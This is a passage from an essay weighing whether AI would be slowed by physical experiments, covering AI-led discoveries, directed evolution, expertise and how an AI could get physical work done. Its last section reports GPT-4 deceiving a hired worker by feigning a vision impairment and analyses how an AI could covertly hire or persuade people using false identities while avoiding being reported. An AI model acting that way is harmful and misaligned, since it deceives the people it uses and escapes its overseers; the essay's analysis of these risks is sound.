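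Building faster instruments also takes experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could order a single bacterium engineered to make every drug it wants to test, instead of sending a laboratory many separate orders. They also imagine bacteria that respond quickly to radio instructions. Either would speed up laboratory work but not the drugs' action on the body, and someone would first have to run experiments to get the bacteria to work.

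Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which read out the sequence of human DNA. They point out that people expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, which matches the official figures. They also write that most of the genome was mapped in the final two years. This is wrong, because the project announced a draft covering about 90 percent of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it finished.

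Better methods sped up the sequencing of the human genome, but to use them laboratories bought hundreds of automated sequencing machines. Reading DNA also divides easily into millions of similar tasks. The example therefore shows that intelligent people with a large budget can speed up a slow step, but not that intelligence alone can. About 8 percent of the genome remained unread until 2022, largely because its repetitive stretches required machines that could read longer pieces of DNA.

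### Searching old results for new discoveries

Finding the answer in old results requires computing power and data that somebody else paid to collect, but no new experiment. Anthropic announced a discovery of this kind in September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that AI agents running the company's Claude model found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

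Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a massive DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours in total. They picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

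Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to his private Claude account. He told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denies that Claude trained on users' conversations and says its biologists have no access to them, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

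The dispute matters a great deal for judging how much the AI did by itself. If information from Mestre's drafts had reached the model, or if the biologists already knew where to look, the 21-hour search would be weak evidence of how well AI finds things that nobody has noticed. The dispute matters less for whether old data contained a discovery, because on both accounts the pattern was in data from a 2022 experiment. Mestre says that his group analysed the same data that, according to Anthropic, the AI found by itself.

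Anthropic's scientists have begun testing the enzyme system, but Scripps News reports that they haven't determined its function, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that Anthropic says human scientists do all of the laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre, who studies genomics and AI at King's College London, says that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and turning it into useful knowledge. Searching the records replaced the first step of the research, but scientists still have to do the rest in the laboratory.

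### Building for every hypothesis

Sometimes a builder can avoid choosing between hypotheses. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the makers of GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

Some people in the early GPS programme doubted that the relativistic correction was necessary, so a test satellite launched in 1977 carried an atomic clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time at a rate within about 1 percent of the prediction, and then switched the correction on. The switch meant that a wrong guess wouldn't ruin the satellite, but the engineers still ran the test.

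This was easy because both hypotheses required almost the same satellite. Other cases are much harder. Five independent yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and a device that works for all of them may be too heavy, too expensive or impossible to build. A doctor who can't decide between ten drugs can't safely give a patient all ten, because the drugs may interact. The method also doesn't protect against possibilities that nobody considered.

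The example of space probes has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that experimenting with probes is so expensive that engineers take great care to get them right, and pack in many instruments that they can control from Earth. But part of that care is testing. Engineers shake probes, freeze them and put them in vacuum chambers before launch, so much of the experimentation takes place on the ground.

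Once a probe has left, its instruments limit what scientists can learn from it. In 1976 two Viking landers ran several tests for life on Mars. One test gave the result its designers expected from living microbes, but another instrument found no organic matter that scientists could attribute to Mars. In 2008 another lander detected perchlorate in the soil. Perchlorate can destroy organic matter when heated, and the Viking instrument had heated its samples, which may explain the missing organic matter. The Viking scientists could think of follow-up experiments, but they couldn't send the landers new equipment.

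### When a simulation can replace a test

According to *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, a simulation can often replace an experiment when the result doesn't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or would take too much computing power to simulate.

Predicting how a system behaves can take a lot of computation even when people know the rules exactly. Describing the quantum state of n interacting particles, each with two possible states, can take 2^n numbers, which is about 10^15 for 50 particles and 10^30 for 100. Chemists therefore use approximations. These work well for many molecules, but chemists have to compare the results with measurements to find out which ones.

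Robots are a more encouraging case. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI systems now learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. Engineers make this work partly by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and sensor delays, so the controller learns to cope with a wide range of conditions. If the real robot falls within that range, an inaccurate simulation may be good enough. This is another way of building for every hypothesis, and it fails when the real world differs from the simulation in some respect the engineers didn't vary.

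Errors matter more when someone uses a simulation to search for the best design, because the search favours designs whose scores are too high. Suppose the true quality of designs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulation adds independent errors with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of 1,000 designs will score about 4.6 on average, but its true quality will average only about 2.3, because half of its score comes from lucky errors.

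Searching a million designs instead raises the average true quality of the winner to about 3.4. But if the simulation's errors are three times as large, that average is only 1.5, which is worse than for the winner from 1,000 designs with the more accurate simulation. Experiments that make the simulation more accurate can therefore improve the winner more than a thousandfold increase in computing power does.

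Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system searches by repeatedly generating candidate programs, keeping the best scorers and improving them. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that in fields such as materials science the top scorers are only leads, because someone still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it.

Living cells are among the hardest things to simulate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes "virtual cell" models, which aim to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes without laboratory work. Like AlphaFold, these models draw on earlier biological data. They are most likely to replace a test when the cell and the drug resemble ones that biologists have already studied, but biologists would also have learned the least from those tests.

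### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Intelligence saves the most money when guesses are expensive to check. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is right, a researcher who picks at random has to check about 1,000 on average. That costs $10 at one cent per check, but $10 million at $10,000 per laboratory test. A researcher whose guesses are right one time in ten would reduce the laboratory bill to about $100,000. Even someone whose first guess is always right would still need one test to convince anyone else.

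Mathematical ideas are relatively easy to test. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step at negligible cost. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. They credit systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates with improving bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

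In February 2026 mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result. One part of Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and another looks for flaws in them. Even in mathematics, human review can become the bottleneck. Thang Luong, who led the project, expects AI to produce breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can review them, which he calls "proof indigestion". The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what it is supposed to mean.

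Some empirical questions are nearly as easy to check because the data already exist. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes thousands of variations of a program and scores them automatically. It produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). AI research is a mixed case because its experiments need compute.

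Experiments in drug research are expensive. A paper published in *Nature* in May 2026 describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself and Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

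The result is promising, but it rests on only five drugs. Two of them worked, and if Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, there would have been a 30 percent chance that both were among them. Peltz's laboratory did the physical work, testing the drugs on cells and small lumps of tissue, so the results don't show that the drugs would help patients.

People also had to do the laboratory work for Robin, an AI system from the non-profit research group FutureHouse that *Nature* featured in 2026. Robin took over much of the thinking between rounds of experiments by proposing what to test, analysing the results and using them to suggest further drugs. It identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, but the experiments were again on cells rather than patients.

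Co-Scientist's best-known success was on a question that one laboratory had already answered. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some bacterial genes spread between species. The genes use tails taken from viruses to get into new hosts. Google DeepMind reports that Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first among five within two days, although the team hadn't published it.

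The team had, however, published a paper in 2023 showing that such genetic elements take tails from viruses, so part of the answer was already in the literature. Still, having the remaining step at the start might have saved years of failed experiments. But Penadés could tell that the first answer was correct only because his team had done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible explanations to test.

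### Robot-run laboratories

Robots can run more tests and shorten the gaps between rounds. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays, while an AI system interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the laboratory runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots don't shorten the time a powder needs in the oven, so much of this gain presumably comes from working through the night, running samples in parallel and not waiting for someone to read the results.

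People still have to intervene in the robots' work. When a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops and an alert wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

Interpreting the results has been a bigger problem. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Running more tests didn't help establish what the lab had made. A better AI system might have interpreted the measurements correctly, so this failure is evidence against relying on speed alone.

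Automation also covers only some kinds of experiment. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says in Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation works mostly for some chemistry and is much harder with animals. He also says that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in such laboratories, writes that automation cannot make natural processes run faster.

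### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI speeds up thinking but most experiments stay as slow as before, untested ideas should pile up. The first large survey to look for such a backlog found some evidence of one. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues combined a survey of scientists with an analysis of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The team came from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities.

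The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. Peter Hall reports that about 44 percent of the 637 people surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and that 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Checking the AI's output used up part of the time saved. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it on checking. Someone in that group who saved seven hours would keep less than five and a quarter. In laboratory fields, checking a prediction can require running the experiment it was supposed to replace. Codreanu says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that he doesn't expect the need for checking to disappear as models improve, because clinical tests and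 replication are central to the scientific method.

These figures fit the view that thinking and testing are complements, but they are weak evidence of how strong the bottleneck is. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. The answers are also impressions, not counts of hypotheses or experiments. More than half of the scientists did not report a growing backlog. The study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, so where the backlog grew, the extra ones may have been poor.

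A laboratory with a backlog of hypotheses can also benefit from thinking better about which to test. Suppose it has 100 hypotheses, five of them correct, and can test ten a year. If it chooses at random, it will confirm about one every two years. If it ranks them perfectly, it will confirm all five in the first year with the same equipment. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help with this choice, although about half of the scientists surveyed said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Once the ranking puts all five correct hypotheses among the first ten, the laboratory can save tests by improving it further, but it won't confirm any more of them that year. It then needs new hypotheses worth testing.

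## Data, practice and trial and error in place of intelligence

A laboratory has to choose its hypotheses well because it can run only a few tests. If it could run enough of them, it could try almost anything and keep what works. Natural selection produced the eye this way, with no understanding of optics. People can also manage a task with less intelligence if they learn a method from others or practise for long enough.

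### Trial without insight

Chemists copy natural selection to improve enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. They introduce random mutations into an enzyme's gene, put the altered genes into bacteria, measure how well each enzyme works and repeat the process with the best ones. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method, called directed evolution. In its first demonstration, in 1993, she and Keqin Chen tested about 4,000 variants of an enzyme to make it work in surroundings it wasn't adapted to. The helpful mutations were mostly in loops on the enzyme's surface, not at the site where the reaction takes place, according to the 2026 review *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation*. A chemist working from theory would probably have started with the reaction site.

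*Loops around the Heme Pocket Have a Critical Role in the Function* reports how many variants a later project screened in each round to make a bacterial enzyme work faster on a chemical related to lignin, the tough material in wood. The team screened about 600 variants in the first round, and the best was five times as active as the original. Among about 3,500 descendants of that variant, the top four were another 1.5 to 1.9 times as active, or roughly 7.5 to 9.5 times as active as the original. The team then shuffled pieces of the best genes together and screened about 1,980 of the results. The search took about 6,000 trials in all, and the team didn't need a theory of the enzyme to choose the mutations.

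Proteins use 20 standard amino acids, so varying just six positions gives 20^6, or 64 million, combinations, as *PROFICS*, a paper on a bacterial selection system, points out. If each position contributes independently, a chemist can find the best combination by testing the 19 alternatives at each position separately, which takes only 114 variants. But if the protein works only when all six positions are right, a near miss looks the same as a complete failure, and the chemist has to test about 32 million variants on average.

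Real proteins lie between these extremes. Two mutations may each be harmful alone but helpful together, and a search that keeps only improvements will usually miss the pair. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* describes directed evolution as a walk that only goes uphill. Such a walk ends on a nearby hilltop, even if a much higher one lies across the valley.

Natural selection has the same difficulty. *Synonymous Genes Explore Different Evolutionary Landscapes* explains that it generally relies on a path where every step improves the protein, although chance sometimes carries a population through a step that makes the protein worse. According to *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes* (Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin, 2011), experiments on enzymes show that only a small fraction of the possible paths are open to evolution. A designer who understood the protein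 could make the necessary changes all at once.

Even a little reasoning can reduce the number of trials needed. *Optimisation strategies for directed evolution without sequencing* describes a statistical method that estimates which amino acids are associated with high performance and combines them in the next generation.

### Mass screening and the quality of the test

On a larger scale, drug companies have tried to replace insight with mass testing, using robots to test huge collections of compounds (high-throughput screening). *Badapple*, a paper on compounds that give misleading results in many such tests, refers to the "documented failure of high-throughput alone to improve productivity". But screening usually produces promising compounds if experts choose the collection well.

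Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the inflation-adjusted cost of industrial research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Drugs also became more likely to fail in clinical development than they had been in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley argue that this could have happened only if powerful obstacles cancelled out the period's technical gains or many of those gains were illusory. The rise in cost may have several causes, including stricter regulation, so it alone doesn't measure the value of screening.

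Using a more accurate test can improve the final choice as much as screening many more candidates, as in the search for the best simulated design. If laboratory scores and real benefits to patients follow a joint normal distribution, raising the correlation between them from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000.

Enzyme chemists can often measure exactly what they want, but drug companies have to rely on a substitute for the effect on patients. To find a better substitute, they need to understand the disease or have data from patients.

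### Inherited know-how

People can also improve tools without understanding them. *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (ASU News, 2019) describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex, Rob Boyd and colleagues gave volunteers a four-spoked wheel on a sloping track. Each volunteer moved weights along the spokes to make the wheel roll faster, and the next volunteer saw that volunteer's last settings and their speeds. The wheels became faster over several rounds of this, but the volunteers' understanding of the physics did not improve.

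Trial and error works less well when only designs very close to the best one give good results. In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) asked volunteers to design a virtual arrowhead for simulated hunts. Volunteers could improve their designs step by step when designs near the best one also did fairly well. When near misses gave no useful feedback, copying other people solved the problem.

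The safe way to prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is hard to discover alone. Thorough leaching and toasting make the root edible, but *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that cyanide can do serious harm over many years in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who skipped a step would save work and see nothing wrong, so reasoning from personal experience could make the food more dangerous.

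The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who uses the manioc example, also collects stories of explorers who died where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Northwest Passage with two fully equipped ships. Ice trapped them in the Canadian Arctic, where the last of the crew starved three years later (Holmes, 2016). The Inuit had lived there comfortably for generations, and their name for a nearby bay meant "lots of fat". Henrich thinks the crew died because they lacked the Inuit's inherited techniques for living there.

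In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. They saw the local Yandruwandha people making bread from nardoo, a fern, and tried to do the same. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills ate plenty of badly prepared nardoo and died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

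These cases show that human intelligence often can't quickly reconstruct a local culture's knowledge. Nobody had discovered vitamins by 1861, so the explorers had little reason to suspect that a filling food could starve them. A few facts about cooking that people nearby knew would have helped them more than greater intelligence.

The explorers may have had too little time to learn. Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich reply, in a passage quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How culture shaped human evolution*, that such explorers had "ample learning time". This is a fairly good answer for Franklin's crew, who had years, but a poor one for Burke's party. Suppose Burke, Wills and King had known the three steps but not which of them mattered. They would have had eight possible recipes to test. If a bad recipe took a month to show its effects, three men each testing one recipe at a time would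 have needed three months, but Burke and Wills lived for only about ten weeks after returning to their abandoned depot. Even several years may allow few useful experiments when each failure uses up food or makes someone ill.

The stories are also a selected sample. A reviewer in Australian Book Review says that John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory were capable explorers of the same country and that Burke was not. Franklin set out with more than 120 men, who may have needed more food than the land could provide, however well they hunted. The cases are good evidence that capable people can fail because they lack local data, but they can't show how much faster a far better thinker would have learned.

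*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, concludes that data limit intelligence whether it runs on a brain or a computer. It offers the reader a choice between an IQ of 200 and every research paper of the next fifty years. Someone who wants to cure a particular disease would probably do better with the papers. But the essay is wrong to claim that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. Chimpanzees don't learn algebra even with intensive human teaching, so absorbing a culture takes considerable intelligence.

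*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which people's reasoning played an important role in producing innovations, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. An AI model holds much of what human groups have written down, so it has more of this shared knowledge to draw on than a person without a library would, but it still lacks whatever nobody recorded.

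### Practice and feedback

Practice can replace reasoning at the moment of action. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala reviews research on human expertise. Experts recognise a situation and usually know at once what to do, while novices have to reason it out and often still do badly. In one case, a firefighting lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house where a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. As soon as they left, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He couldn't explain his decision at first, but the fire didn't match the expectations he had formed from earlier ones.

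Practice produces this kind of skill only if it comes with feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who perform poorly. Unlike weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, intelligence analysts may never find out who was right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed that skilled intuition needs stable links between clues and outcomes, long practice, and quick, clear feedback.

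Good reasoning can make up for some lack of experience. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best participants had no special expertise on most questions, yet their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. But they also had practice with feedback, because the organisers scored every forecast. Their average error score fell from 0.25 in the first year to 0.07 in the second.

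Old records can also provide practice. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up and try to see what they missed. An AI system could practise this way on a vast number of records at once.

### The argument that AI needs practice in the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that AI systems doing AI research inside a data centre would quickly become superintelligent in most other fields. His argument has five premises:

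1. A system has to practise most tasks before it can do them well.
2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have data that a model could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency, meaning learning more from each example, can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fix it either.
5. The data will therefore become available only through the use of AI throughout the economy.

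The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI system to keep raising its test scores without getting better at real tasks.

To support the first premise, Reed points out that AI companies seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI models, describes an engineer spending a week on a single observed failure. To support the second, he contrasts programming with work such as negotiating or managing a company. The internet contains actual programs, but it mostly contains descriptions of how people do the other work. Reed compares learning from these descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

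He gives two reasons for the fourth premise. First, AI researchers without access to the real task can't tell whether a new model does it better. In one programming benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, markets reveal preferences that, in his view, don't exist as data until people choose.

The third premise matters most for whether intelligence can replace practice. Reed writes that even a huge gain in sample efficiency achieves nothing "if the sum of relevant data is 0." That is true, but the sum is rarely zero, and how much of the existing data is relevant depends partly on the learner. AlphaFold inferred protein shapes partly from sequences that many biologists had collected for other purposes. Even chess commentary usually quotes the moves, so a good enough learner could recover many of the games from it.

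Sotala suggests that an AI system could test its predictions of human behaviour against recorded conversations in emails, forums and videos, without taking part in conversations itself. This would be useful practice, but a record of one negotiator's offer doesn't show how the other side would have answered a different offer. Reed's premise is stronger for skills that depend on the effects of one's own actions.

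Sample efficiency also determines how much real practice a system needs. Suppose one attempt at a task takes a week and a system needs 10,000 attempts to master it. A company would need 1,000 customers to get that much practice in ten weeks. A system that needed only ten attempts could learn the task from one customer in the same time, and the company could then copy the skill to every other instance.

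Reed anticipates a system that learns quickly once it leaves the data centre. He doubts that AI researchers could develop one without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. But they could test it on thousands of games, programs and old datasets with the answers withheld. Nobody knows whether a system that learned quickly from those would also learn quickly how to run a restaurant, and Reed is right to warn against trusting the test scores. His third premise therefore supports the claim that most skills need *some* practice in the world, but not that AI must first spread throughout the economy.

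### Training, thinking time and data in AI models

Developers of AI models can also exchange training for thinking time at the moment of use. Epoch AI models the output of an AI system as

output ∝ I × T^c

T is the compute used to train the model, I is the compute used to run it, and c determines how much of one can replace the other. If c is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute can produce the same output by using ten times as much compute when it runs. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

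A developer can use less compute in training by having a model reason in steps or make many attempts and select the best. A developer can also do the reverse, training a small model for longer or on the outputs of a more capable one so that it needs less compute in use. Epoch AI notes that trading one for the other typically works over only a few orders of magnitude, even when developers combine several methods. A model with a billionth of the training compute therefore can't be expected to catch up by reasoning a billion times longer.

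Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts, 300 attempts give it about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A perfect checker can then pick out a correct answer. But if the checker also accepts 2 percent of the wrong answers, only about a third of the answers it accepts will be right. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem on each one.

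More computing during training can also partly replace data. According to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of repeating it falls quickly after that.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repeated training on the same text with larger models, regularisation and ensembles. Regularisation makes a model less likely to memorise its training text. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so that some of their errors cancel out. With 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the combined method could perform as well as the team's standard method would with about a billion.

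This fivefold saving is an estimate for unlimited compute. The 200 million tokens used are very little text for a language model, but the team predicts that the saving will persist with more data. The team also trained a model one-eighth the ensemble's size that kept 83 percent of the benefit, so the finished model need not need much computing to run. The result counts against Reed's doubt that developers can greatly improve sample efficiency, but a fivefold saving doesn't help when the text lacks the necessary facts.

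A system of modest intelligence can therefore reach some results that would otherwise take great insight, if it can easily make many attempts or draw on a large store of other people's knowledge. Testing it on a single attempt without reference material may greatly underestimate what it can do. In the example above, a test that allows one attempt would show a 1 percent success rate, while a user with 300 attempts and a reliable checker would succeed 95 percent of the time. Someone building a physical device may get far fewer than 300 attempts, because each one takes materials, equipment and skilled labor.

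## Getting physical work done: people, machines and manual skill

An AI system has no hands, so it needs someone or something else to carry out physical tasks. It has four ways to get this work done.

| Means | What intelligence contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people | Dividing up the job, choosing workers, giving clear instructions, noticing bad work | Money, an account in somebody's name, workers near the site |
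| Persuading or deceiving people | Finding arguments, answering objections, keeping a story consistent | A way to reach people, their trust, time to talk |
| Operating connected machines | Understanding the hardware, writing software to control it | A suitable machine, access to it, somebody to maintain it |
| Building new machines | Designing the machines and planning their production | Factories, components, energy, and workers or robots |

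### Paying people

Many human managers never touch what their company makes, so a lack of hands does not by itself prevent an AI from getting physical work done. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares watching Claude run a store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

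Claude failed at the shop through poor judgement, which better models may correct. But the shop's owners had provided the premises, starting money and helpers, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an AI system could obtain them itself. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands, though its list of willing workers doesn't show how much work gets done. Banks and some suppliers check who their customers are, so an AI system acting without its owner's knowledge would need a willing helper or a false identity, while one working for a company can use the company's name and account.

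An AI system that hires people to work at a site it can't visit also has to judge their work from photographs, instrument readings and other people's reports. Suppose a mechanic clears a strainer properly 80 percent of the time, and a gauge reading reveals three quarters of the failures. If the AI system pays for one more attempt whenever it notices a failure, the chance of success rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 92 percent. Without the gauge, the chance stays at 80 percent no matter how intelligent the system is.

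### Persuading and deceiving people

In tests before its release in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a person to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. Researchers used an odd-job website on its behalf to contact a worker, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 deceived the worker by claiming to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI and people are in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. They registered their plans before collecting the data.

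In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could prepare to varying degrees, and the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

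| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
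| AI models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI model restricted to human speed and length had no lead over the coached debaters. The AI's arguments therefore seem to have been about as good as those of some of the world's best debaters, and its lead seems to have come from writing more.

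The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims predicted the effect less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, so false claims seem to have done little to weaken persuasion within a single conversation.

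The fourth experiment is closer to getting something done, because it measured what people did with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is clear.

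Canvassers who are used to talking face to face may be less effective when typing. The participants had also volunteered for paid research, and the money they gave away was a small windfall. The experiments didn't test much larger requests, such as doing a day's work for a stranger or breaking a rule.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading hardly matters for a ten-minute errand, but it does for a long project, where a helper has to stay committed for months.

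Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI system may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade. Contacting more people also increases the risk of discovery. Suppose one stranger in 1,000 would agree to an odd request and one in 100 would report it. Writing to 3,000 strangers would give about a 95 percent chance that at least one agrees, but would produce about 30 reports. If better persuasion raised acceptance to one in 100, 300 messages would give the same chance but still produce about three reports.

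### Operating connected machines

An AI system can depend less on people by controlling machines directly. In August 2025, Anthropic split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and asked each team to make its four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

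Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. Misleading information online led the team without Claude to discard the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Two teams on a single day are a tiny sample. Losing a tool they used every day may also have slowed the team without Claude.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the opening instructions and approved commands. The four repeated tasks that both teams had completed took the team without Claude 361 minutes in total, the team with Claude 181, and Opus 4.7 less than ten.

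Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but lacked the skill to control the ball well enough. The hardware was adequate, because people with a hand controller had nudged the ball home, where they could see it drift and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do so with more time and supporting software.

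What an AI system can do through connected machines also depends on which machines exist, because no system can use a robot vacuum to clear a pump's strainer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones, but only 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids.

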